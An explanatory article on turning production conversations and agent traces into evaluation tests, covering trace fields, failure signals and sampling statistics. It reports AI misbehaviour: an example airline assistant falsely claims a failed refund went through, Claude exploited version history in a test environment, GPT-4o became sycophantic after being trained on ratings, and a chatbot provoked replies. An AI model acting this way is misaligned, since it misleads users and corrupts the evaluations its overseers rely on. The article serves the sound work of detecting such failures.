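# Building AI evaluation tests from production behaviour

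## Why test suites go out of date, and what production records can add

An evaluation suite is the collection of tests that a developer runs on an AI model or product before and after changing it. Developers write these tests by hand, buy them, take them from public benchmarks or generate them with another model. They can also build them from production traffic, meaning the conversations and agent runs of a system in real use. An agent is a model that works through several steps and calls tools, which are programs such as a flight search or a payment service. The developer's servers usually keep some record of when users complain, ask the same question twice or give up halfway, and of when tools return errors. Developers can turn a conversation that went wrong into a test for every later model.

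Turning a production conversation into a test takes work. The conversations developers notice are seldom typical. The record may be missing the sentence that caused the harm, or it may contain a customer's private details. Reviewers may also disagree about what the assistant should have written.

For example, suppose an airline runs a support assistant built on a language model. A customer asks for a refund because the airline cancelled their flight. The assistant finds the booking and calls a refund tool, but the tool returns an error and the refund doesn't go through. The assistant then tells the customer that it has issued the refund and that the money will arrive within five working days. A week later, the customer writes again to ask where the money is.

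### The parts of a test item

A test item is one test in the suite, consisting of an input, an environment in which the model works, and a rule for grading the result. For the refund failure, the input would be the airline's standing instructions to the assistant and the conversation up to the customer's request. The environment would be a simulated refund tool that returns the same error. The grading rule would fail any reply that claims the refund went through.

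The environment matters most for agents, because what an agent says it did can differ from what it did. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The same distinction applies to the refund case.

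A fault in any of the parts can spoil the score, and Anthropic gives an example of each. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, found that a task could ask for a script without specifying a file path while the tests assumed a particular one, so an agent could follow the instructions and still fail. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history that earlier attempts had left in the environment. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where the grading rejected "96.12" because the answer key had "96.124991…". After Anthropic corrected this and other faults and ran the model in a less restrictive software scaffold, the score rose to 95%. The change of scaffold explains an unknown part of that rise, but the test was clearly responsible for much of the original 58% failure rate.

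### How a fixed suite loses value

Even if all the airline's test items are sound, they will go out of date, partly because users change. Suppose the airline introduces vouchers, opens a route to Brazil and starts to receive messages in Portuguese, while the suite still holds last year's refund questions in English. A high score would still be accurate, but it would not show how well the system handles the new messages. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices*, a guide for developers who build on the company's models, lists test sets that do not reproduce the patterns of production traffic as an anti-pattern. Anthropic likewise warns that automated tests can create false confidence when they do not match real usage. Neither company estimates how quickly tests stop matching usage, and the rate presumably differs a lot between a tax adviser and a general chatbot.

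Test suites also go out of date when models pass every item, which is called saturation. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) recall in *Dynabench* that the creators of GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks from 2018, thought it was too hard for the methods of the time, but it saturated within a year. A saturated suite can still catch a regression, but it can no longer rank two good models or register an improvement. Scores become less informative even before saturation, because only the hardest items remain and a large gain in ability produces only a small gain in score. Anthropic reports that the code-review company Qodo was unimpressed by Opus 4.5 at first because its own tests posed single-step coding problems, while the model's gains were in longer tasks.

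A test suite can also miss failures that nobody had seen when it was written. An older model might have misread the airline's fare rules, so the engineers wrote forty items about them. Its successor could pass all forty and still make false statements about its own actions. Kiela and colleagues concede that no one can build tests around models that do not exist yet. The best they can offer is to write items against several different current models and hope that the next one resembles them. Grading can also go wrong with a new model. On a flight-booking problem in the benchmark τ2-bench, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, but its solution was marked as a failure.

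A perfect score on an old suite could therefore mean that the model has few faults, or that the suite doesn't test for the model's faults. Evaluators can find out which by checking recent production records, at least for faults that leave a trace in them.

### Earlier forms of the idea

Software engineers have long recorded what a program did in order to study it later. The survey *Execution replay and debugging* (2000) describes *cyclic debugging* as running a program repeatedly with the same input while closing in on the fault. This works only if the program behaves the same way each time, and programs with several parts running at once often do not. Execution replay solves the problem by recording enough about the first run to force later runs along the same path. Recording disturbs the program, so the tool has to record little and do it quickly. In *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability*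 (2017), O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues built rr, a record and replay system that works on ordinary processors without changes to the operating system's kernel. They list several uses for record and replay, including debugging test failures that are hard to reproduce and forensic analysis of failures in deployed software.

Developers who debug a program from a recording want the same program to repeat its run exactly. To test an AI system with production traffic, a developer keeps the recorded conversation but swaps in a candidate model, the unreleased model under test, to see whether it behaves differently. If the candidate calls a tool with different arguments, the recording may not contain a result to return.

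Dynabench was an early attempt at a research benchmark that people renew continually. Annotators tried to write examples that a current model would get wrong and another person would get right, other people checked them, and the next round began with stronger models. The platform started from an existing adversarial dataset, Adversarial NLI, in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Models of the time that scored above 90% on the two standard datasets for this task could not exceed 50% on the second and third rounds. Across the four initial tasks of Dynabench, between 33% and 44% of the examples were confirmed model errors. Because the annotators were trying to mislead the model, these rates don't show how often an ordinary user would meet an error. Kiela and colleagues accept that texts written for this purpose may be unnatural, and they recommend combining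 them with naturally collected data. *Dynatask* (2022) followed with a software library for creating tasks on the same platform.

Production traffic is the natural data that Dynabench lacked. Its users want a refund or a working program, and they write their messages without payment, whereas an Adversarial NLI example cost about a dollar to write and validate. (Reviewers still have to judge the production conversations, which is where much of the cost goes.)

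AI companies now recommend building tests from production data as a routine practice. OpenAI advises developers to "log everything" so that they can mine the logs for good test cases. It lists production data as one source for a test set, and the last step of its recommended process is a continuous loop in which developers run the tests on every change, monitor the live application for new cases and add to the set over time. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, which can be enough early on because early changes to a system tend to have large effects. It directs teams with a live product to their bug tracker and support queue. Both companies sell models, and OpenAI also sells evaluation tools. Their advice is based on experience with their own products and customers, and neither guide includes a measured comparison with test suites built from other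 sources.

### What a trace contains

Telemetry is data that a system records automatically about its runs, such as timings, errors, tool calls and user actions. A trace is the ordered record of one run, with its messages, tool calls, tool results and settings. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for telemetry, has been developing standard field names for generative AI. The software vendor Greptime (2026) points out that conventional tracing had entries for web requests and database queries but none for an agent's run.

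The standard is unfinished. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved these conventions into their own repository in June 2026, and on 21 August they still had the status "Development" and no official release. The table therefore draws on OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, published before the move. A span is the record of one operation, such as a call to the model or a tool, and its start and end times give the duration. "Opt-in" means that recording is off unless the developer turns it on.

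| Content | Field | In the invented refund case | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of operation | `gen_ai.operation.name` | `chat` for a model call, `execute_tool` for the refund call | Required |
| Model requested | `gen_ai.request.model` | The name the airline's software asked for | Required if available |
| Model that answered | `gen_ai.response.model` | The exact version that replied | Recommended |
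| Conversation | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | One identifier for the whole exchange | Required if available |
| Settings | `gen_ai.request.temperature`, `gen_ai.request.max_tokens` | Randomness and maximum length of the reply | Recommended |
| Standing instructions | `gen_ai.system_instructions` | The airline's rules for the assistant | Opt-in |
| Available tools | `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | Booking search, refund tool | Opt-in |
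| Messages to the model | `gen_ai.input.messages` | The customer's request and earlier tool responses | Opt-in |
| Messages from the model | `gen_ai.output.messages` | The false statement about the refund | Opt-in |
| Reason for stopping | `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` | `stop`, a normal end | Recommended |
| Amount of text | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | Counts of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes | Recommended |
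| Tool | `gen_ai.tool.name` | The refund tool | Recommended |
| Tool arguments and result | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Booking number and amount; no result, since the call failed | Opt-in |
| Error | `error.type` | The class of error from the refund tool | Required if the operation failed |

With the default settings shown in the last column, the airline's engineers would see a refund call that ended in an error, followed by a model call that ended normally. They would not see the sentence that misled the customer. They also could not tell whether the assistant received the error, because the text that the application passed back to the model is part of the input messages, which they would not see either. If the application had dropped the error and passed back an empty reply, its code would need fixing at least as much as the model.

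OpenTelemetry leaves message content out of traces by default because it is large and often sensitive. For production, it recommends storing the content separately, under its own access controls, and keeping only a reference in the trace. Not all vendors follow this default. *Build AI agent evals from production conversations*, a recipe from Sentry, which sells monitoring software, relies on a version of Sentry's software that records inputs and outputs unless the developer opts out. Whether a failure can become a test item may therefore depend on whether the system was already recording content when the failure happened.

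The wider field list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* also includes fields for the score and explanation given by a grader (the person, program or AI model that decides whether a response passes). The list has no dedicated field for a customer's thumbs-down or for the state of the airline's refund database. The airline has to collect those itself and match them to the trace, for instance by using the conversation identifier.

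### Three jobs for a production-derived item

A developer with a complete trace can use the conversation in several ways, most obviously as a regression test, which guards against a known failure. Anthropic says a suite of these tests should have a pass rate near 100%, so that any drop signals a fault. A single run of a test is weak evidence, because a model's output varies. An assistant that handles the failed refund correctly three times out of four would often pass one run and look repaired, but its chance of passing three in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%.

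Estimating a failure's prevalence, the share of responses or conversations in which it appears, requires a representative sample, meaning conversations drawn with known probabilities from all traffic. Developers can also run a candidate model on a whole sample of recent traffic to predict its failure rates after release. Representative samples often miss rare failures. If the false refund message occurs in one conversation in 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has about a 61% chance of containing no case of it.

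The developer may also want to test the system on hard cases. Sentry recommends sorting exported conversations by token count, highest first, because it says agents struggle in the longest ones. This is a sensible way to find difficult cases, but the resulting sample is a poor guide to how the average customer fares.

One set of items rarely serves all these purposes well, because each requires a different choice of conversations. If a candidate model fails 10 of 50 regression tests, the 20% is the share of old failures that it repeats, and nobody can convert it into a failure rate for all customers without knowing how the 50 were chosen. A representative sample consists mostly of easy conversations that good models already pass. Some teams therefore use separate suites. Descript, which makes video-editing software, runs one for quality and another for regressions, according to Anthropic.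 An item's purpose can also change, as when a hard case that models have learned to pass moves into the regression suite.

The airline's refund conversation could serve in any of these roles, and it goes through five steps. First, a signal draws attention to it, which might be the tool error followed by a cheerful reply, or the customer's second message. Second, sampling determines whether it enters alone, as a known failure, or as one of many conversations drawn at random. Third, an engineer builds the test item by cutting the conversation off at the customer's request and supplying a refund tool that fails in the same way. Fourth, someone labels the item, deciding whether the assistant only has to avoid the false claim or must also tell the customer how else to get the money. Fifth, the item joins the suite, where someone has to maintain it and eventually decide whether to retire it.

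## Signals that point to failures in live use

When the airline's refund failed, the refund tool logged an error, and a week later the customer wrote again. Both are behavioural signals, meaning anything in the telemetry or the conversation that suggests the system behaved well or badly. Engineers can search all their production traffic for such signals, which takes far less effort than reading it. The kind of signal strongly affects how many failures they find and how many false alarms they get.

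### Ratings and reports

Many chat applications let users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a response, or report it with a comment. The application stores the click with the response, so the developer knows which response the user disliked, and a comment may explain why. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because users sometimes like responses that are bad for them.

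That post is OpenAI's account of an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which it began to roll out on 24 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI started to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI used ratings both to train the update and to test it before launch. The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, it added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't estimate how much the ratings contributed. Before launch, OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a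 small number of users receive the new version and the developer compares their ratings and usage with those of other users. The results were good, but a model trained on ratings should get good ratings, so they were weak evidence that the model had improved.

OpenAI's stored tests looked good too, but none of its pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the model because trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. After the rollback, it began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to block launches over problems such as deception or personality, even when A/B results look good. OpenAI had admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post from earlier the same week, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

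Ratings of Anthropic's Claude show a similar problem. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over personal decisions, for instance by having Claude write every message in a courtship. Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. An engineer who reads only the thumbs-down conversations will tend to miss them.

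### What users write and do next

A message such as "I asked for a refund, not a voucher" is implicit feedback. The customer is continuing the conversation, but the wording shows that the last reply failed. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) distinguished four kinds of negative feedback: the user rephrases the request, says that the answer is wrong, says how to correct it, or asks for something it left out. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections. One was WildChat, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their conversations. There, 30 of 34 second user messages contained feedback. Positive feedback was rare in both collections.

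*WildFeedback* (2024) found feedback in far fewer conversations from the same collection, about 12.8% of those with more than one turn. Differences in definition probably explain much of the gap. *WildFeedback* used GPT-4 to look for signs that the user was satisfied or dissatisfied, whereas Liu and colleagues also counted requests such as asking for a label on a chart's axis. A user who makes that request may be pointing out an omission, or may have only just thought of the label.

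Models have had trouble even detecting implicit feedback. With the best prompt Liu and colleagues tried, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback messages in the fully labelled conversations, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. Current models would presumably do better, but perfect detection is unlikely. When two of the paper's authors labelled the same conversations, their Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) was only 0.70.

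Praise in a conversation can mislead in the same way as a thumbs-up. The other collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, comes from a site where visitors compare models. Many of its prompts that preceded praise were attempts to get the model to break its safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it.

Abandonment is even harder to interpret. A customer who leaves halfway through may have given up, or may have found what they needed in the last reply. A long conversation doesn't show that the user is satisfied either. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), researchers made a chatbot favour messages that were likely to get a reply or prolong the conversation, and its messages tended to be more controversial or less friendly. They suggest it may have been provoking people into writing back.

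### Worsening mood

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses changes in users' mood to look for failures that its tests don't cover. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, act as judges. They read past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it and pick out those in which the user's mood gets worse, whether through open complaint or a gradual change of tone. For each of these, a judge considers whether ChatGPT did anything that could have caused the change, and supports its diagnosis with quotations. Models then cluster the diagnoses to find common themes. OpenAI uses mood only to choose conversations for inspection and does not optimise for it, a restriction that seems wise after the GPT-4o episode.

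Conversations with worsening mood were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The post doesn't give the underlying rates, which greatly affect how useful this signal is. If 2% of other conversations contained a violation, about 4% of the flagged ones would, and a reviewer would still read about 24 clean conversations for each bad one. At rates like these, the mood signal would only narrow the search, and the judge would still have to identify which flagged conversations contained violations.

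In one of Sheahan's examples, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data but didn't make clear whether it should remove entire rows. ChatGPT wrote a macro that deleted entire rows, without asking first or providing a backup. The user ran it and wrote back, surprised and annoyed, that it had deleted all their data. Without that message, a judge would have struggled to spot the mistake, because the request fitted either reading.

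In another conversation, a user asked ChatGPT to rewrite a message pleading with someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. ChatGPT had earlier cautioned against asking for money, but it wrote the message anyway. The judge flagged the conversation because it classified the pleas in the draft as signs of the user's own distress. Sheahan calls this a fortunate catch and notes that the reply probably didn't violate the Model Spec.

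OpenAI also compared the diagnoses for different models. The comparison reproduced differences already known from social media and release notes, such as GPT-5 being less colloquial and making fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o. This is reasonable evidence that the judges respond to real behaviour. The evidence would be stronger if the judges had found a new problem and a separate test had confirmed it.

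Some models are better judges than others. Sheahan had several models find problems in a fixed set of conversations and rate their severity from 0 to 7, then compared the results with human experts' labels. GPT-5 did better than o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, and o3 did better than o1, which was about a year old. The better judges' severity ratings were closer to the experts'. These judges also had higher F1 scores, mainly because they found more of the problems. F1 combines the share of problems found with the share of flags that are correct.

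However, OpenAI built the test set from production traffic and from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, and included a larger share of problems than ordinary traffic contains. The judges' flags are therefore more likely to be correct on the test set than in live use. If a judge catches 80% of problems and wrongly flags 5% of sound conversations, 94% of its flags are correct on a test set where half the conversations contain a problem, but only 14% are correct in live traffic where 1% do.

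### Errors, loops and unusual length

Developers of conversational assistants looked for signs of failure in system records before the current models arrived. *A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* (2020) includes stock replies such as "I don't know that one", missing replies, slow responses and low confidence in speech recognition among its signals. For agents, *TrajectoryDB* (2026), a proposal for a database of agent runs, adds retries, timeouts, error codes and rate-limit events, in which a service temporarily refuses further requests. These signals take almost no effort to collect, and a program can count them without interpreting any language.

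Error signals also miss many failures. Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, had a language model study the outputs of agent steps and write rules for recognising errors and warnings. When applied to failed runs, the rules flagged a problem in 25 of 44 from one collection and in only 9 of 29 from a retail benchmark, in which an agent serves a customer under a company's policies. An agent can cancel the wrong order with a valid tool call, which produces no error. A run that does contain an error may still succeed, since agents often recover by retrying or taking another route.

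When GPT-5-mini also read a shortened version of each trace, detection rose to 43 of 44 and 26 of 29. But the test contained no successful runs, so a judge that flagged every run would have scored 100%. The experiment doesn't measure how many false alarms the judge would raise in live use.

For the airline, a good rule might flag runs in which the refund tool returned an error and no later refund call succeeded. It would catch the original failure and ignore runs in which the assistant retried successfully. Loops, in which an agent repeats the same call with the same arguments, are easy to find with a similar rule.

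Length and cost are less dependable signals. Sentry's advice to start with the longest conversations has some support. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) cites a finding by Majgaonkar and colleagues that longer and more variable runs of coding agents are often associated with failure. But what a long run indicates depends on the model. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) covers 126 combinations of agent framework and model. On one framework, weak models stopped early while strong models explored for more than 40 turns. A length limit tuned on an old model might therefore flag the best runs of a newer one.

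Signals from the user and from the agent can complement each other. *TRACER* (2026) describes a method that predicts failures from signs of uncertainty on both sides of a conversation. Without the agent's side, the method lost about 85% of its advantage over the best competing method, and without the user's side it lost about 70%. A company that buys its model may have no access to internal measures, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each word, but it may be able to use visible behaviour instead. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) found that the visible behaviour of web-browsing agents predicted failure about as well as internal measures did, though not for every model and benchmark.

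### Outliers and new clusters

An engineer who writes a rule for tool errors or loops has to know in advance what those failures look like. Statistical methods can work without this knowledge by picking out conversations that are merely unusual. They usually start from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. A developer can compute an embedding for every conversation, then look for outliers or for clusters that did not exist last month.

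Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Clio, a system that Anthropic built to cluster conversations without having employees read them. A model extracts "facets" from each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. Clio embeds one of these descriptions from each conversation and groups similar ones with k-means, which divides points into a set number of clusters, each around a central point. A model then reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and a summary. There can be thousands of clusters, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. Analysts can explore it on a map and colour the clusters by another facet, such as the fraction of refusals. Clio discards clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any whose summary still reveals private information.

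Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic chats with known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. The test shows that Clio can sort conversations by topic, but not that it can find failures. Anthropic has also used Clio in its safety work, where it revealed a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam and showed where the company's safety classifiers flagged too much or too little. A run over 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

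Clio discards clusters below a minimum size, so an analyst who relies on it to build tests won't see failures that affect only a handful of users.

Sharma and colleagues later applied Clio to 1.5 million Claude conversations and found severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality in fewer than one in a thousand. *CanaryBench* (2026) and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examine whether private details can leak through cluster summaries. Companies now sell related tools for agents. In TWIML AI's podcast episode *How to Find the Agent Failures Your Evals Miss with Scott Clark* (2026), Clark explains how his company, Distributional, turns traces into "vector fingerprints" and clusters them. He says this has exposed "lazy" hallucinations in tool use that standard tests miss, but Distributional sponsored the episode, and the episode notes contain no measurements.

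### Testing a suspected pattern on every trace

An engineer who finds a suspicious cluster still has to work out what its conversations have in common and whether that explains the failures. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath et al., 2026) describes a system built at Scale AI that automates this work. Given a question, such as why an agent fails, a coordinating model sends out "Scouts", which read a sample of traces and propose hypotheses. It then assigns the most promising hypotheses to "Investigators". Each Investigator extracts the relevant feature from every trace in the collection, compares groups such as failed and successful runs, and marks the hypothesis confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. The coordinator can order more rounds of either kind. The final report contains only confirmed findings, each with its frequency, supporting traces and a suggested fix.

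In traces from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, the model had used Python in 112 wrong answers. In 94 of these, the code ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematics, so a search for tool errors would have missed all 94.

In the main experiment, professional engineers had 90 minutes to improve an agent's scaffold (the prompts, tools and control code around the model) for spreadsheet tasks. The original scaffold solved 27.0% of the held-out tasks. Six engineers with a report from Insights Generator raised this to 57.4% on average, while six with a report from a simpler arrangement of Claude Code agents reached 43.2%. On APEX-Agents, a set of longer professional tasks, the averages were 20.5% and 18.4%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.053). Twelve experts, rating individual findings without knowing their source, scored the two systems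 almost equally, at 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5.

The 30-point gain may not all be due to the report, because the experiment had no group of engineers who worked without one. In an automated version of the experiment, a coding agent that received neither traces nor a report still raised the pass rate on the spreadsheet tasks from 41–44% to 78%. With reports from Insights Generator, it reached 84%. All the engineers in a group also read the same report, so the human study compares only one report from each system.

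Purely statistical methods did badly. Manglik and colleagues looked for significant differences and clusters among 40 to 60 measured features of the traces, then had a model write up the results. In 48 comparisons with reports from Insights Generator, an AI judge never preferred the statistical reports. This result suggests that statistics do little to explain unusual runs, though they may help identify them.

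Insights Generator has not yet been shown to work on live traffic. The benchmark traces came with grades, which production conversations lack, so its Investigators could compare successes with failures from the start. With Claude Opus 4.6, an analysis cost about $44 on the two smaller benchmarks and $174 on APEX-Agents. With GLM-5.3 Flash, a cheaper open-weight model, the cost fell to between $8 and $19 a report. The paper mentions building evaluation sets as a natural use for the findings but leaves it to future work.

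### Failures without a signal, and signals without a failure

Complaints, corrections and ratings all depend on the user noticing a problem. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) estimated how often users give no sign that something went wrong. They had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, and it found a failure in 63% of them. In 79% of those cases the user gave no overt sign of a problem, while 12% of the failures were clearly visible and 9% were mixed. Often the user just left. In other cases the assistant pursued a goal the user didn't have and neither side remarked on it, or it gave a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepted it.

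The 79% figure is probably too high an estimate of what a developer would miss. In 63% of the conversations the user wrote only one message, so they had no chance to complain in a later one. Among longer conversations, the figure falls to 50%. The labels are also uncertain. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of cases, but both worked from the same list of signals that AI models had tagged beforehand. When they worked from the conversations alone, agreement fell to 86%.

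Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 single-message requests from the collection. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, which was almost inevitable because no user saw the new answers.

Even if the true figure is 50%, an airline that relies on complaints would overlook half of its failures, and those would differ in kind from the ones customers report. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and see it break. A customer who hears the wrong baggage allowance from the assistant may discover the error only at the airport. The airline can catch this kind of error by checking conversations that no signal has flagged, preferably chosen at random, against its own rules and booking records.

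Signals also appear when nothing has gone wrong. The table gives some invented examples for the airline.

| Signal | Possible failure | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | The assistant misstated the fare rules | The customer dislikes the fare rules |
| Rephrased request | The assistant misunderstood | The customer remembered another detail |
| Abandonment | The customer gave up | The last reply answered the question |
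| Tool error | The assistant claimed a refund that never happened | The assistant retried and succeeded |
| Very long conversation | The assistant is stuck in a loop | A family of six is changing its flights |
| Outlier | The assistant replied in the wrong language | Someone wants to travel with a harp |
| New cluster | The assistant mishandles vouchers | The airline has just introduced vouchers |

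An anomaly is therefore a reason to check a conversation, but it doesn't prove that the assistant failed. Embeddings measure how similar conversations are, not whether the assistant was right. If the assistant gives every customer the wrong baggage allowance, those conversations will sit in the middle of a large, stable cluster and won't stand out as anomalies. Trends need the same caution. Sharma and colleagues saw the share of worrying conversations in Claude's feedback data rise, particularly after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. They did not attribute the rise to the models, because the mix of people who give feedback or users' trust in AI may have changed.

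Before writing a test, an engineer should read the flagged conversation and decide what the assistant did wrong, if anything. It also helps to look for the same behaviour in unflagged conversations. If it is just as common there, the signal has little to do with the fault. The failure rate among flagged conversations can't be used as an estimate for all traffic unless the engineer corrects for how the signal selected them.

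## How the choice of conversations affects what the tests show

To correct for how a signal selects conversations, an engineer needs to know what share of the traffic the signal flagged and how often the unflagged conversations fail. Suppose the airline's assistant handles 1,000,000 conversations in a month, and signals such as tool errors and repeated questions flag 20,000 of them, or 2%. Failures occur in 10% of the flagged conversations and 0.5% of the unflagged ones.

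The flagged conversations then contain 2,000 failures and the unflagged ones 4,900, so the true failure rate is 0.69%. An engineer who reads only flagged conversations will see a rate of 10%, more than 14 times the true rate, and will miss 71% of the failures.

The airline doesn't know these figures in advance, so it has to estimate them from a sample. Its reviewers can read and label 2,000 conversations.

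### Ways of drawing a sample

Uniform sampling gives every conversation the same chance of selection, here 1 in 500. The reviewers would find about 14 failures, and the share of failures in the sample estimates the share in all traffic without correction. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used this design at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They drew user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, kept each conversation up to the chosen message, and had a candidate model write the next reply.

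They sampled by message, so a conversation with 20 user messages was 20 times as likely to supply a test as a conversation with one. The failure rate also depends on the unit. If one reply in a 20-reply conversation contains a false statement, the failure rate for that conversation is 5% counted by reply and 100% counted by conversation, so the airline has to choose one unit and use it throughout.

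Signal-triggered sampling draws only from the flagged conversations, so all 2,000 labels would go to them, and the reviewers would find about 200 failures. This method collects material for regression tests with the least labelling, but it gives no information about the unflagged 98% of traffic.

In stratified sampling, the engineer divides all traffic into groups that don't overlap, called strata, and draws a chosen number of conversations from each. The strata could be flagged and unflagged conversations, or different languages. If 1% of customers write in Portuguese, a uniform sample of 2,000 would contain about 20 of their conversations, whereas a stratified sample can include 300.

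Importance sampling gives each conversation its own chance of selection. A classifier might score every conversation for risk, and a program would draw high-scoring ones more often. This uses more of the detail in the score than dividing conversations into a few strata would, but the engineer has to record a separate selection probability for every conversation.

### Weighting the sample back to all traffic

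A stratified sample deliberately contains too many conversations from some groups, so the raw share of failures in it is misleading. The correct estimate weights each stratum by its share of the traffic:

overall failure rate = sum over strata of (share of traffic × failure rate in the stratum)

For the airline, this is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.5% = 0.69%.

Inverse-probability weighting does the same for any design with known chances of selection. Each sampled conversation counts as one divided by its chance of selection, because it stands for that many conversations in the traffic. With πᵢ as the chance of selecting conversation i, and N as the number of conversations in all traffic, the estimate is:

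overall failure rate = (1/N) × sum of 1/πᵢ over the failures found

Suppose the airline labels 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged conversations. Each flagged conversation has a 1 in 20 chance of being selected, and each unflagged one has a 1 in 980 chance. If the reviewers find 100 failures among the flagged conversations and 5 among the unflagged ones, the estimated total is 100 × 20 + 5 × 980 = 6,900 failures, or 0.69% of the million conversations.

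The method works only if every conversation has a known, non-zero chance of selection. If the airline samples only flagged conversations, the unflagged ones have no chance of selection, and the formula gives 0.2% however many labels the airline buys. The method also fails when support staff forward conversations that strike them as odd, because nobody can work out how likely they were to forward any particular one, so there is no weight to apply.

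Overlapping signals can produce wrong weights even in a careful design. Suppose a program draws 10% of conversations with tool errors and, independently, 20% of conversations with a thumbs-down. A conversation with both signals has a 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28% chance of selection. An engineer who assigns it a 10% or 20% chance will give it too much weight. The safest practice is to store each conversation's chance of selection when it is drawn, since the rules behind the signals may change later.

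### Finding failures and measuring their rate

With weighting, both the uniform and the stratified designs give the right answer on average. They differ in how many failures they find and in how far a single sample is likely to miss the true rate. The usual measure of this second quantity is the standard error. When each stratum is much larger than its sample, the standard error of a stratified estimate is approximately:

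√( sum over strata of W² × p(1 − p) / n )

Here W is the stratum's share of traffic, p is its failure rate, and n is the number of labels allocated to it. The table compares four ways for the airline to allocate its 2,000 labels.

| Design | Flagged labelled | Unflagged labelled | Failures found, on average | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | about 40 | about 1,960 | 14 | 0.19 percentage points |
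| Flagged only | 2,000 | 0 | 200 | No valid estimate |
| Equal split | 1,000 | 1,000 | 105 | 0.22 percentage points |
| Optimal allocation | 160 | 1,840 | 25 | 0.17 percentage points |

Reviewers find more than seven times as many failures with the equal split as with uniform sampling, but their estimate of the overall rate is less precise because each unflagged failure stands for 980 conversations. They expect to find five of these failures but could easily find three or eight by chance, which would move the estimate to about 0.49% or 0.98%. The flagged half of the sample gives a very precise estimate, but only for 2% of the traffic.

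Optimal allocation minimises the standard error of the overall failure rate by making each stratum's sample proportional to W × √(p(1 − p)), where W is the stratum's share of all conversations and p is its failure rate. Flagged conversations fail 20 times as often as unflagged ones, but this rule samples them only about four times as densely. Engineers who trust their flags would probably choose a much higher ratio, which would give a worse estimate of the overall rate.

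The rule requires the failure rates the airline is trying to measure, so in practice engineers label a few hundred conversations first and use the resulting rough estimates to plan the rest. The gain in this example is modest, saving 430 labels, because uniform sampling would need about 2,430 to match the precision of 2,000 allocated by the rule. With a better signal, such that the flagged 2% contained 90% of all failures rather than 29%, 2,000 well-allocated labels would give the same precision as about 11,000 uniform ones.

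A developer should therefore use one sample to find failures and another to measure how common they are. The airline could spend part of its budget on flagged conversations, to collect material for tests, and the rest on a uniform sample used only to estimate the failure rate. If the budget allows only one sample, optimal allocation is a reasonable compromise.

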